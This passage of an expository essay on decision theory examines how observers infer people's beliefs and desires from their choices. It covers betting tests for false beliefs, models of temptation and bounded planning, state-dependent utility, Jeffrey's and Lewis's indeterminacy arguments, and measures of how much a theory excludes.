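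Mongin proposes asking people to make choices, judge general rules, and then make a different set of choices. He would give weight to the people whose final choices fit the rules they accepted. This would screen out people who agree with everything and people who merely repeat themselves. But it would also exclude anyone who sincerely accepts a rule and keeps failing to follow it, and an interpreter looking for mistakes is especially interested in such people.

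When people revise a choice to fit a rule, that is still useful evidence that the choice was a mistake, provided they could as easily have dropped the rule and don't also revise their choices to fit a silly rule. By that standard, an interpreter has some support for treating Nora's circular choices among drinks as a mistake, and much less for treating her choices between Allais's lotteries as one.

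### Bets with known odds

In "Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis" (2007), Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed a way to detect some mistakes without asking anyone to reconsider. They argued that bets can reveal false beliefs, provided that people bet on events they have no other reason to care about, such as the coin in Ramsey's method.

Suppose someone is about to toss a fair coin four times, and Nora makes two choices between tickets. H stands for heads and T for tails.

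| Ticket she takes | Ticket she refuses |
|---|---|
| £9 if the tosses go HHHT | £10 if they go HHHH |
| £9 if the tosses go TTTH | £10 if they go TTTT |

If winning nothing has utility 0, her first choice implies

$$p(\text{HHHT})\,u(£9) > p(\text{HHHH})\,u(£10)$$

If she prefers £10 to £9, by however much, she must think HHHT more likely than HHHH. But each sequence has a 1 in 16 chance, so she has accepted a smaller prize at the same odds. Her second choice has the same fault. She seems to think that tails is due after three heads, which is the gambler's fallacy.

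Could she reasonably suspect that the coin is biased? A bias towards tails would justify her first choice, and a bias towards heads would justify her second, but no bias justifies both. Being unsure of the bias doesn't help either. If the chance of heads is $h$, the two unbroken runs together are more likely than the two broken ones by

$$h^4 + (1-h)^4 - h^3(1-h) - (1-h)^3h = (2h-1)\big(h^3-(1-h)^3\big)$$

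The two factors on the right always have the same sign or are both zero, so the difference is never negative. No matter how Nora divides her credence among possible biases, she can't think both broken runs more likely than the unbroken ones unless she thinks one toss affects the next.

This false belief changes how we should interpret her other choices. Say she bets £10 on red at a roulette table after a run of black. On a European wheel, 18 of the 37 pockets are red, so she loses about 27p on average. An interpreter who assumes she knows the odds must conclude that the excitement is worth at least 27p to her. But if her credence in red is 0.6, she expects to win £2 on average, and she may not enjoy roulette at all.

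To reach this conclusion, the interpreter has to assume that Nora wants more money, that she doesn't care about the coin, and that she has no good evidence for a link between tosses. Someone defending her rationality could deny the second assumption and say that she prefers £9 won when luck turns to £10 won on a streak. We can test this by raising the prizes to £900 and £1,000. A taste for changes of luck that is worth a pound or two to her won't make up for losing £100, but a strong enough belief that tails is due will make her take the smaller prize again. The defender can reply that the taste grows with the prize. It would then have to grow at exactly the rate that produces the same choices as a false belief, and the interpreter would need some other reason to think she has it.

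The method finds only false beliefs about odds. It can't explain what happens with Allais's lotteries, because people who choose between those have been told the odds. A related test is to look for choices of an option that is plainly worse in money terms. Herweg and colleagues used this pair, with prizes in euros:

| Lottery | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
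| First | 0 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Second | 9 | 9 | 0 | 30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30. The first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second only a 38% chance, so anyone who cares only about money should take the first. Yet in an earlier experiment with the same lotteries but smaller prizes, 42% of 90 people took the second. They may have misjudged the chances. Or they may have noticed the last column, where someone who took the first lottery gets nothing and sees that the second would have paid €30. Someone who takes the second never faces as large a regret.

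Herweg and colleagues also showed 112 other people a simple list of each lottery's prizes and chances, without showing which prize in one lottery was matched with which prize in the other. None of them chose a worse lottery. The list may have prevented mistakes by making the better option easy to spot, but it may also have taken away people's reason for choosing the worse one, because it removed the information they would need to foresee regret. Among people who could see how the prizes were matched, the clear cases divided almost evenly between mistakes and intentional violations.

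### Inferring goals and errors together

Other researchers describe particular errors in advance and let a program work out which goals and errors best explain what someone did. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this in "Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents" (2016). Their simulated people walk around a neighbourhood looking for somewhere to eat. They may not know which places are open, and they may give too much weight to whatever is close. A reward with utility $U$ that is $d$ steps away has a present value of

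$$\frac{U}{1+kd}$$

where $k$ measures impatience.

Let $k$ be 1, and suppose a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10 to Nora if she gets it immediately, and a doughnut is worth 4. The café is five minutes from her home. One branch of a doughnut chain is two minutes from home in another direction, and a second branch is on the way to the café, three minutes from home. When she sets out, the café is worth 10/6 = 1.67 to her and the nearer doughnut is worth 4/3 = 1.33, so she heads for the café. When she reaches the second branch, a doughnut is worth 4 and the café, still two minutes away, is worth only 10/3 = 3.33, so she buys the doughnut.

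If she could foresee this, she might take a six-minute route that avoids the shop, because from home the café would still be worth 10/7 = 1.43. Evans and colleagues modelled both naive people, who don't expect to give in, and sophisticated people, who plan around it.

An observer who assumes good planning will conclude from the naive walk that Nora likes doughnuts best, and will have trouble explaining why she ignored the nearer branch. The program considers several explanations and weighs each by how probable it was beforehand and how well it predicts the walk. With some invented figures, the calculation looks like this:

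| Explanation | Probability beforehand | Probability of this walk | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes doughnuts best, plans well with random slips | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Likes the café best, gives in to temptation | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Likes doughnuts from the second branch best | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.27 |

Temptation becomes the best explanation, although it was unlikely at the start. If the explanation in the third row had started at 0.10 and the one in the first row at 0.80, the third would have been the best. Evans and colleagues ruled out the third explanation by assuming that both branches are equally good to the person. That assumption is sensible for doughnuts, but it limits which differences between outcomes may count, and it does not come from observing the walk.

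They compared their model with one that assumed nearly optimal planning, and with the judgments of people who saw the same walks. Their model, which allowed for temptation, could infer a preference for the café from a walk that ended with a doughnut. People also explained such walks by temptation or ignorance. This agreement is evidence that the model resembles ordinary interpretation, but not that either is right about real walkers, since the walkers were imaginary.

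In "Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents" (2020), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues studied how to infer people's goals even when their plans fail. Their simulated people look ahead a limited and varying number of steps, act on the partial plan they have found, and then plan again. In one test setting, a player collects keys to unlock the doors between them and a gem. A player who wants a gem behind two doors might look only as far as the first, set off with one key, and get stuck. A program that allows for short-sighted planning can still work out which gem the player was after. Standard inverse reinforcement learning instead treats departures from the best plan as random slips. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method inferred goals more accurately than this standard method, including from behaviour with failures and backtracking, and needed far less computing time.

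Both models need a short list of possible goals and a description of the errors people might make. These restrictions exclude the planners in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which could make any goal fit any behaviour. The results therefore show that goals and errors can be separated, provided that the list includes the right goal and the description covers the right errors.

Later work checked part of the answer against outside evidence. In "Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets" (2024), Athul Paul Jacob, Abhishek Gupta and Jacob Andreas inferred how much planning people do, partly from records of human chess games. Their estimates were related to the players' skill, which supports reading weak moves as the result of limited search by someone who wants to win, rather than as good moves by someone with an odd goal. Chess makes this easier because we already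 know what nearly all players want.

Mistaken beliefs and desires can lead to the same behavior, so behavior alone may not show which explains a choice. Dominik Straub and colleagues encountered this problem in "Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors" (2025), which infers people's expectations and costs from simple movements. Someone who keeps throwing short of a target may expect targets to be nearer than they are, or may dislike the effort of a long throw. Both can produce nearly the same throws, so a model may be unable to tell them apart even when it has the right form.

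## How much do preferences leave open about beliefs and desires?

More evidence often shows whether a false belief or an unusual desire explains a choice. Suppose, then, that the interpreter knows every preference Nora has, and that she makes no mistakes. If her preferences obey Savage's axioms, his theorem settles her credences and utilities only by relying on an assumption about utility that her preferences can't confirm.

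### Utilities that depend on circumstances

Suppose an insurer offers Nora one of two free policies. One pays £100 if she falls ill next year, and the other pays £100 if she stays well. She doesn't mind which she gets. An interpreter who uses Ramsey's method will conclude that she thinks illness as likely as not. But she may give illness a credence of only 1/4 and value the £100 three times as much if she is ill, perhaps because she would be off work.

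| Credence in illness | £100 when ill | £100 when well | Policy that pays if ill | Policy that pays if well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/10 | 5 | 5/9 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows how to do this for any number of states. Let $p$ be the credences that Savage's theorem yields, and let $q$ be any other credences that give every state some chance. If we say that prize $x$ has the utility

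$$u_s(x) = \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(x)$$

in state $s$, then $q(s)\,u_s(x)$ equals $p(s)\,u(x)$. Every term in the expected-utility sum stays the same, so every option keeps its value. Nora's preferences between policies therefore fit any credence in illness except 0 and 1.

She obeys Savage's axioms in every row of the table. Under the axioms, news can't reverse her preference between two prizes. Illness doesn't make her want less money, so it can make money matter more to her without violating them. Savage's theorem gives a single probability function only if we assume that each prize has the same utility in every state. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, calls this assumption a convention, because no choice between bets could show it is false.

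The statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld raised the problem in 1990 with an example about currencies. In a version with simpler numbers, a foreign crown will be worth either £1 or £3 next year, and Nora values money in proportion to how much of it she has. One interpreter describes her prizes in pounds, assumes that a pound is equally useful to her in both cases, and finds that she gives each case a credence of 1/2. Another describes the same prizes in crowns and assumes that a crown is equally useful to her in both cases. Nora values a bet that pays one crown if crowns are worth £3 three times as highly as a bet that pays one crown if they are worth £1. The second interpreter therefore finds credences of 3/4 and 1/4, even though both interpreters have applied Savage's theorem correctly to the same preferences.

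Treating "£100 when ill" and "£100 when well" as different outcomes seems quite reasonable, since people plainly care about the difference, but it doesn't solve this problem in Savage's framework. Savage needs, for each outcome, an act that produces it in every state, and nothing can give Nora "£100 when ill" in a state in which she is well. Ramsey's ethically neutral propositions don't solve the problem either. If Nora doesn't care for its own sake whether a coin lands heads, the odd readings of her bets on the coin are false. But Baccelli points out that her choices between the bets don't show that she doesn't care.

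Other choices might help if Nora can influence whether she falls ill. The policy that pays in illness weakens her reason to look after herself, and the policy that pays in health strengthens it. If she values the money equally in both cases, the two effects are the same size. If her credence in illness is 1/4 and she values the money three times as much when ill, the first effect is three times as large. An interpreter could therefore learn something about how she values the money in each case from how each policy changed her diet and exercise. Karni bases a theory on choices like this, in which people choose actions and bets together, sometimes after receiving information such as a cholesterol test result. Some economists think we can separate a person's credences from utilities that vary with the state only if the person can influence which state occurs. Baccelli disagrees, and also argues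 that theories other than expected utility are less exposed to the problem. Even if such influence is enough, this method won't reveal Nora's credences about things she can't influence, such as the weather.

Karni and David Schmeidler suggest using a different sort of preference in *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016). The interpreter asks Nora to imagine that the odds of illness are even, whatever she really thinks, and to say whether she would rather have £100 when ill or when well. If the money matters more to her in illness, she will choose to have it when ill, and her own credences don't affect the answer. But nobody can give her even odds of falling ill, so the interpreter has to rely on her word. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli argues that any complete solution requires preferences that go beyond choices.

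### Jeffrey's theory

In Richard Jeffrey's theory, people rank propositions, which we can think of as pieces of news. "It will be sunny on Saturday" may be better news to Nora than "it will drizzle on Saturday". The desirability of a proposition *A* is the average utility of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by how likely she thinks each of them is, given *A*:

$$V(A) = \sum_{w} C(w \mid A)\,V(w)$$

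Here *C* is her credence, and each *w* is a complete way for the world to be. Lewis and Davidson both relied on this theory in their accounts of interpretation.

But many pairs of credences and utilities produce the same preferences. Set the zero of the utility scale at the value of news that Nora is already certain of, and choose any number $k$ that keeps $1 + kV(X)$ positive for every proposition *X*. Then we can replace her credences and utilities by

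$$C'(X) = C(X)\,\big(1 + kV(X)\big) \qquad\qquad V'(X) = \frac{V(X)}{1 + kV(X)}$$

Schwarz's *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content* gives the rule in this form, apart from a change of unit. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that if the set of propositions is rich enough, these are the only changes we can make besides moving the zero or changing the unit.

Suppose that Nora has planned a picnic for Saturday. Setting $k$ at 0.5 gives a second reading of her attitudes to the weather:

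| News about Saturday | Credence | Utility | New credence | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Sun or storm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.4 |
| Sun or drizzle | 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.975 | 0.15 |
| Sun, drizzle or storm | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Drizzle | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.375 | −0.67 |
| Drizzle or storm | 0.6 | −0.67 | 0.4 | −1 |
| Storm | 0.1 | −1.5 | 0.025 | −6 |

Both columns of utilities rank the seven pieces of news in the same order. But on the original reading Nora thinks drizzle more likely than sun, and on the new one she thinks the reverse. On the new reading she also dreads a storm much more but thinks one much less likely. In each row, credence times utility is the same on both readings, because any change in credence is offset by a change in utility.

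In this example, $k$ can be anything between −1 and 2/3, which allows any credence in sun above 0 and below 2/3. The range depends on the values of the best and worst possibilities. If there were no limit to how good or bad possibilities could be, every value of $k$ except 0 would make $1 + kV(X)$ negative for some proposition, so Nora's preferences would determine her credences. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people have preferences without limits, and object that such preferences could hardly be necessary for having beliefs and desires.

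Abram Demski explains the rule with a picture in *probability is real and value is complex*. Each proposition is an arrow whose horizontal length is its credence and whose height is its credence times its utility, so its slope is its utility. To find the arrow for "sun or drizzle", we lay the arrows for sun and drizzle end to end. Tilting the whole drawing changes the credences and utilities, but as long as every arrow still points to the right, the order of the propositions by utility stays the same.

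The new readings can be strange. In Demski's example, a traveller must go left or right, and thinks two possible worlds equally likely. In one, the left path leads to a golden city (worth 1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In the other, the left path leads to a swamp (−0.5) and the right path to a pleasant village (0.5). The traveller goes left, because more is at stake in the world with the city. Suppose that the traveller was at first equally likely to take either path, and that we change the credences with $k$ at 0.5. On the new reading, the traveller still goes left, but thinks that the city is twice as likely as the swamp if they go left, and that the village is two and a half times as likely as the bandits if they go right. The traveller treats taking a path as evidence that it leads somewhere nice. The traveller's preferences don't rule out this reading, but an interpreter could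 reasonably reject it because the beliefs are odd.

The rule also preserves some comparisons between credences. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that we can't use Jeffrey's theory to tell whether someone thinks a successful career and snow in London is more likely than a successful career and snow in Copenhagen. That is true only if the person cares where it snows. If the two outcomes are equally good to them, the rule multiplies their credences in both by the same number, so whichever was more likely stays more likely. An interpreter who knows the preferences that Jeffrey's theory uses can therefore compare a person's credences in things the person values equally, much as Ramsey compared heads and tails. It is harder to compare credences in things the person values differently, such as sun and drizzle on the day of a picnic.

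### Twisting beliefs and desires together

Lewis argued in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) that we can often change a person's beliefs drastically without changing anything they would ever do, provided we change their desires to match. Elliott works through the argument with numbers in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* (2021), and we can apply the same numbers to an oak tree.

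Imagine one complete life that Nora might lead, including everything she does and experiences. In this life she plants an oak, which is still healthy when she dies. After that it may soon fall, live for a century or live for five centuries. Give the whole life a credence of 0.6, which is far too high for anything so specific but keeps the arithmetic easy.

| Reading | | Oak soon falls | Lives a century | Lives five centuries | Average utility of this life |
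|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Credence | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | |
| | Utility | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Twisted | Credence | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | |
| | Utility | 7 | 7 | 5 | 7 |

On the ordinary reading, Nora hopes that the oak will last for centuries and thinks that it probably will. On the twisted reading, she is certain that it won't last for five centuries, and would like that least. The average is the same on both readings. For example, (0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 9) / 0.6 = 7.

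New evidence cannot separate the two readings, because we have already fixed everything that Nora sees and hears in this life, including anything she reads about oaks. A new experience either rules out the whole life or raises all three credences in proportion, so the average stays at 7. Nora will therefore make the same choices on both readings, whatever happens to her. If we change her attitudes in this way for every life she might lead, we can give her almost any beliefs about what she never observes. Schwarz uses the same method to reinterpret an ordinary person as certain that unobserved emeralds are blue.

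An interpreter might try offering Nora a bet on the oak. Schwarz points out that Savage's theory seems to allow such bets, since it includes an act that leads to a good outcome if unobserved emeralds are green and a bad one if they aren't. But this assumes that winning the bet and getting the same good thing in some other way can count as the same outcome. They can't if an outcome is a complete possible world, because worlds in which Nora made different choices have different histories. A practical bet would also have to pay out during her life, when nobody knows how long the oak will live.

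Lewis stated his argument in terms of Jeffrey's theory, but the argument doesn't depend on that theory's details. Robert Williams adapted it to Lewis's causal decision theory, in which people weigh what their acts would cause, and Elliott adapted it to theories like Savage's.

### Other evidence and other menus

Lewis's argument seems to conflict with Savage's theorem, but Elliott thinks both can be right because they start from different facts. Savage's theorem starts from a complete ranking of acts, while Lewis's interpreter knows only what Nora does, what she has experienced, and what she would have done if her experience had been different. Some philosophers have answered instead that Savage assumed too many acts. Elliott doesn't think this fully explains the apparent conflict, because Lewis's argument would still work with a much richer set of options.

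Suppose that on a wet morning Nora's options are, from best to worst, an umbrella, a raincoat, a taxi, and a newspaper held over her head. She takes the umbrella. To find out whether she prefers the taxi to the newspaper, Lewis's interpreter would have to know what she would do after learning only that she was going to take one of those two. No experience would teach her exactly that. If she came downstairs and found her umbrella and raincoat gone, she might suspect a burglary. We would then learn from her choice what she prefers when she suspects a burglary, which may not be what she preferred before.

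Economists often ask instead what Nora would have chosen if the taxi and the newspaper had been her only options. Elliott argues that the answer doesn't reliably reveal her actual preferences either. If her beliefs stayed the same, she would still reach for the umbrella, because she would think it was there. So her beliefs must change along with her options. But people nearly always have a great many options, including singing and going back to bed. To believe that she had exactly two, Nora would have to rethink much of what she knew about the world, and her choice would reflect her new beliefs.

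Elliott accepts that small changes to a menu may leave a person's other beliefs more or less as they were. If a café runs out of tea, we can learn from Nora's next order whether she prefers coffee to cocoa. Small changes like this cover most of the comparisons people make when they interpret one another. They don't give us the whole ranking that Savage's theorem needs, because many comparisons in that ranking require situations very unlike Nora's own.

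### The trilemma

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson collect these difficulties into a trilemma for radical interpretation, which has to work from physical facts alone. They argue that every existing theorem of this kind leaves beliefs underdetermined, doesn't apply to ordinary people, or requires information that a radical interpreter couldn't get.

Jeffrey's theory leaves beliefs underdetermined. This also affects language, at least in Davidson's version of radical interpretation, where the interpreter works out what people mean partly from which sentences they hold true. Suppose that Nora holds a sentence true if her credence in it is above 0.5. She then holds "It will be sunny on Saturday" true on the new reading of her picnic but not on the original one. An interpreter who tries to make her sentences come out true would have different evidence in each case, and might translate her differently.

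Savage's theory demands too much of ordinary people. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu showed in 2018 that we need only two constant acts instead of one for every consequence, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think that even two are too many. If Nora gives some credence to a meteorite killing everybody next year, she must be able to rank a constant act that has the same consequence whether or not everybody dies, and it is hard to see what that act could be. The theory also requires information that the interpreter doesn't have, because it starts from a list of states, acts and consequences, and we may not be able to tell from the physical facts whether Nora divides things up in the same way.

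Richard Bradley tried to remove the underdetermination in Jeffrey's theory by adding preferences about conditionals. His doctoral dissertation, *The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997), proves that if someone's preferences among conditionals are rational, only one probability function fits them. In a later example, you might prefer to learn that white wine will be served if dinner is chicken than to learn that beer will be served if dinner is beef. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that no choice could reveal this preference. If we offer someone chicken with wine or beef with beer, they are choosing between two meals rather than two conditionals.

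This seems too quick. A host could let Nora give the kitchen one of two instructions, "if it's chicken, serve white wine" or "if it's beef, serve beer", and leave everything else to the cook. Her choice would be fairly good evidence about the two conditionals, but only because we know what the instructions mean to her. A radical interpreter doesn't know this yet, so the objection still works against radical interpretation.

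Joyce (1999) adds facts about comparative belief to Jeffrey's theory, such as the fact that Nora is more confident of drizzle than of sun. A single fact of this kind can exclude many readings. In the picnic example, it requires

$$0.5\,(1 - 0.5k) > 0.4\,(1 + k)$$

so $k$ must be less than about 0.15 and her credence in sun less than about 0.46. With enough comparisons, only one probability function remains. But Joyce does not try to derive the comparisons from preferences. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson conclude that the theory can't help a radical interpreter, who would need to know some of Nora's beliefs before starting.

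Anyone who speaks Nora's language could ask her which she thinks is more likely, drizzle or sun. In everyday uses of decision theory, we already know a good deal about the person, so the trilemma threatens these uses much less than it threatens the claim that physical facts and decision theory together determine what people think. Even against that claim, the trilemma applies only to the theories we have now. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson don't claim to have shown that a better one is impossible, though they think it foolhardy to expect one.

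### Reasonable attitudes, bubbles and indeterminacy

Lewis thought his argument showed why fitting a person's behaviour isn't enough, not that we can never know what people believe. An interpreter also needs a principle of charity, which favours reasonable attitudes, to choose among the readings that fit equally well. Nora has seen old oaks and read about older ones, so it would be unreasonable for her to be certain that hers won't last.

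It matters that this limit covers desires as well as beliefs. Elliott considers whether we could do without the limit by identifying beliefs and desires with separate brain states and asking what each would do in combination with others. This distinguishes the ordinary reading of Nora from the twisted one. If we combine her ordinary beliefs with her twisted desires, the average utility of the life with the oak falls to 6, and if we combine her twisted beliefs with her ordinary desires, it falls to 4.5. But we can also rearrange the ordinary numbers, giving the three futures credences of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and utilities of 9, 6 and 3. The average is 7 again, and Elliott shows that we can't tell this reading from the ordinary one by any recombination. On this reading, Nora plants an oak, expects it to fall soon after her death and hopes that it will. To reject this reading, we need some view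 about what it is reasonable to want.

Williams described another strange kind of interpretation in "Representational Scepticism" (2016). On this "bubble" interpretation, a person gives very little credence to anything happening outside their immediate surroundings and doesn't care about it. Suppose Nora posts a birthday card to her sister in Australia. On the bubble interpretation, she hardly believes that Australia exists, and she wants to push a stamped envelope through a slot. We can adjust her other desires in the same way, so that all her actions still make sense in terms of their nearby effects.

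In later work, including his book *The Metaphysics of Representation*, Williams proposed that the correct interpretation is the one that makes a person most responsive to reasons. Nora's beliefs and desires should fit together, but her beliefs should also respond to her evidence, and her actions to what there is good reason to do. She has photographs of her sister in Sydney and talks to her every week, so disbelieving in Australia would be a poor response to her evidence. There is also little reason to push envelopes through slots for its own sake. Hattiangadi has replied that the proposal still leaves beliefs and desires underdetermined.

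The appeal to reasons works much better against bubbles and hopes for dead oaks than against the insurance example. Someone with Nora's medical history might sensibly give illness a credence of 1/4 or 1/2, and might sensibly value money three times as much when ill or only a little more. The first two rows in that table both describe a reasonable person, so we can't choose between them by asking which is more reasonable. We would have to look at how she behaves when she can affect her health, or ask her.

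We could also accept that some questions about Nora's mind have no answer. Davidson compared different acceptable interpretations of a person to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which give different numbers for the same temperature. The comparison fits a change in the zero or unit of Nora's utilities, but not the two readings of her picnic. Changing from Celsius to Fahrenheit never changes which of two rooms is colder, whereas changing readings changes whether she thinks sun is more likely than drizzle.

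Hattiangadi and Stefánsson allow for indeterminacy where people's attitudes are themselves indeterminate. If Nora has no exact credence in rain, an interpretation that gives her a range is more accurate than one that gives her a single number. But if she has looked at the forecast, expects drizzle and would say so at once, it is hard to believe that there is no fact about whether she thinks rain more likely than not. We just can't work out what it is from her preferences among pieces of news about Saturday alone.

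## When does an attributed belief or desire explain behaviour?

An interpreter who has found beliefs and desires that fit everything Nora has done so far will also want them to help predict what she does next. If she hates carrying an umbrella, we can guess that she won't want to carry a heavy coat either. Buchak's second objection to dividing outcomes without limit is that we can no longer make such guesses. Nora's preferences in one situation then imply nothing about her preferences in a slightly different one, so the explanation isn't robust.

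### Maurice's next holiday

So far Maurice has chosen between only two options at a time. He chose Rome over mountaineering, home over Rome, and mountaineering over home. Suppose that this year he can have any of the three. Which will he choose?

None of the six possible orderings of the three holidays fits Maurice's earlier choices. If the interpreter splits only "home" into two options, according to whether Maurice could have gone to the mountains, exactly one of the 24 possible orderings fits. The mountains are on offer this year, so staying at home would be cowardly, and this ordering predicts that Maurice will go to Rome.

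If the interpreter counts the options on offer as part of each outcome, each of Maurice's three choices rules out half of the remaining orderings, leaving 90 of the 720. These 90 differ on all 12 comparisons that his choices don't settle. For example, 75 of them rank "home, over Rome" above "home, instead of mountaineering", as we would expect of someone who minds being a coward. In the other 15, he likes staying at home more when the alternative was mountaineering. None of the 90 covers this year's offer, because "Rome, when all three were on offer" isn't among the six outcomes. The interpreter has to add three more outcomes and can rank them in any order.

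Attributed beliefs become useless in the same way. Nora's decision to leave the umbrella at home fitted a credence in rain of 0.6 with one set of utilities and 0.3 with another. Suppose she also has washing to dry. Hanging it outside is worth 3 to her if the weather stays dry and −3 if it rains, and drying it indoors is worth 0. With a credence of 0.6, hanging it outside has an expected utility of −0.6, so she should dry it indoors. With a credence of 0.3, hanging it outside has an expected utility of 1.2, so she should do that. We can therefore learn something about why she left the umbrella from what she does with the washing. But if the interpreter can assign any utility to "dry washing, on a day when I had no umbrella", both credences fit whatever she does.

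### Measuring how much a theory excludes

In 1991 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed scoring a theory by the share of observed behaviour that fits it, minus the share of possible behaviour that it allows. A theory that allows all possible behaviour therefore scores 0, even though it fits everyone.

We can try this on Maurice, who can choose from the three pairs and the full menu in 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways. We assume that he goes to Rome this year, and we ignore ties.

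| Theory | Ways of choosing it allows | Fits Maurice? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each holiday has one utility | 6 of 24 | No | 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 |
| Home has a second utility when the mountains are on offer | 10 of 24 | Yes | 1 − 0.42 = 0.58 |
| Every outcome is tied to its menu | 24 of 24 | Yes | 1 − 1 = 0 |

The score of the theory in the middle row comes from the fourth choice. On the three pairs alone, the theory allows all eight ways of choosing and would also score 0. So an interpreter who thinks of cowardice only after hearing about Maurice's first three choices has a plausible explanation that has not yet passed a test.

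In 2011, Timothy Beatty and Ian Crawford applied Selten's measure to household demand by working out which ways of dividing a budget are consistent with maximising some utility function. Nora's two shopping trips show why this is useful. She spent £10 on each trip, and apples and pears swapped prices in between. Her purchases contradict each other only if each day's basket would have cost less than £10 at the other day's prices. A third of the baskets she could buy on each day meet this condition, so if she chose at random, she would contradict herself only one time in nine. The theory therefore allows eight-ninths of what she might do, and it scores only 0.11 even if every shopper in town passes the test. If prices had stayed the same and Nora had had more money on the second day, she could not have failed the test, and the theory would have scored 0.

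Selten's measure counts only exact fits, which can be misleading. In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2026) imagine data that are pairs of numbers between 0 and 1. One theory says that the second number is larger than the first. Another allows only pairs that fall on the black squares of a fine chessboard. Each theory allows half of the possible pairs, but the chessboard theory hardly restricts the data, because every pair it excludes is close to one it allows. Einsiedler (2026) points out another problem in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*. When a theory is a formula with a few adjustable numbers, the data it fits exactly usually make up a zero share of the possible data, so all such theories count as equally strict on Selten's measure.

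Fudenberg and colleagues therefore measure how *closely* a theory can fit data that somebody has made up:

$$\text{restrictiveness} = \frac{\text{average error of the theory's best fit to random data}}{\text{average error of a simple baseline on the same data}}$$

If the baseline is a special case of the theory, the score lies between 0 and 1. A theory that can fit anything scores 0, and one that fits random data no better than the baseline does scores 1. The theory about the larger number scores about 0.30, and the chessboard about 0.02.

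Fudenberg and colleagues applied their measure of restrictiveness to an experiment in which 179 people in Zurich gave their certainty equivalents for 25 gambles with two prizes. A certainty equivalent is the sure sum that a person finds as good as a gamble. For comparison, they generated 1,000 random sets of answers in which better prizes or better chances always raised a gamble's value. Their baseline valued each gamble at its average payout. A later version of prospect theory, with three adjustable numbers, had a restrictiveness of 0.28 and achieved 95% of the possible improvement over the baseline in predicting the real answers, a figure they call completeness. A theory of disappointment had a restrictiveness of 0.47 and a completeness of 27%. Prospect theory therefore did much better on the real data, but it would have done fairly well on almost any data in which people prefer better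 gambles.

How much a theory excludes also depends on what we ask people. The same version of prospect theory had a restrictiveness of 0.57 for a set of gambles with three prizes, and 0.83 for gambles with six.

### Figures for expected utility

Einsiedler used the same 25 gambles and included expected utility theory, in a form where an amount of money $z$ has utility $z^\alpha$. The only adjustable number is $\alpha$, which controls how quickly extra money loses its value. One of the gambles was a 95% chance of 20 Swiss francs. Its average payout is 19 francs, but people valued it at 15.16 francs on average. Expected utility theory values a chance $p$ of 20 francs at

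$$20 \times p^{1/\alpha}$$

so $\alpha$ would have to be about 0.185 to match this answer. But with that value of $\alpha$, an even chance of 20 francs is worth less than half a franc. The theory can fit one answer easily, but it then makes claims about the others.

| Theory | Adjustable numbers | Restrictiveness | Completeness, fitted to the data | Completeness, using earlier estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
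| Prospect theory | 3 | 0.14 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| Disappointment | 2 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| Expected utility | 1 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Average payout | 0 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

(The restrictiveness figures are lower than those of Fudenberg and colleagues mainly because Einsiedler compares each theory with the worst possible rule instead of with the average payout.)

In the last column, Einsiedler drew the adjustable numbers from a range that earlier research had made plausible, instead of fitting the theories to the Zurich answers. Expected utility theory kept 85% of its completeness, prospect theory 66% and the theory of disappointment only 3%. When Einsiedler instead drew $\alpha$ evenly between 0.01 and 1, expected utility theory predicted people's answers worse than the midpoint between the two prizes did. Einsiedler also has a combined measure, which counts what the plausible range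 excludes as well as what the formula excludes. By that measure, the restrictiveness of expected utility theory rises from 0.34 to 0.88.

Lewis's Principle of Charity already suggested that most of what we learn about people from expected utility theory comes from what we assume about their utilities, and those last two results put numbers on this. Even the 0.34 figure depends on assuming that 20 francs is the same outcome whichever gamble it comes from. If an interpreter could give "20 francs, from this gamble" its own utility, the theory would fit any answers, and its restrictiveness would be 0.

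The figures in the table also describe average answers. Einsiedler found that expected utility theory predicted individual respondents' answers less accurately than a method that used no information about the person. A completeness of 0.62 should therefore give little reassurance to an interpreter who wants to understand Nora rather than the average resident of Zurich.

A procedure can also fit real answers well without excluding much. Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, gave a language model the average valuations of the 25 gambles and asked it to write a program that predicts them. One version wrote the program in a single attempt, and the other could run code and revise its work. Both reached a completeness of about 99%. But when given 100 random valuations that followed some consistent rule, the first version had a restrictiveness of 0.33 and the second only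 0.03. The second could have found a good formula for nearly any consistent population, so its success is weaker evidence about this population.

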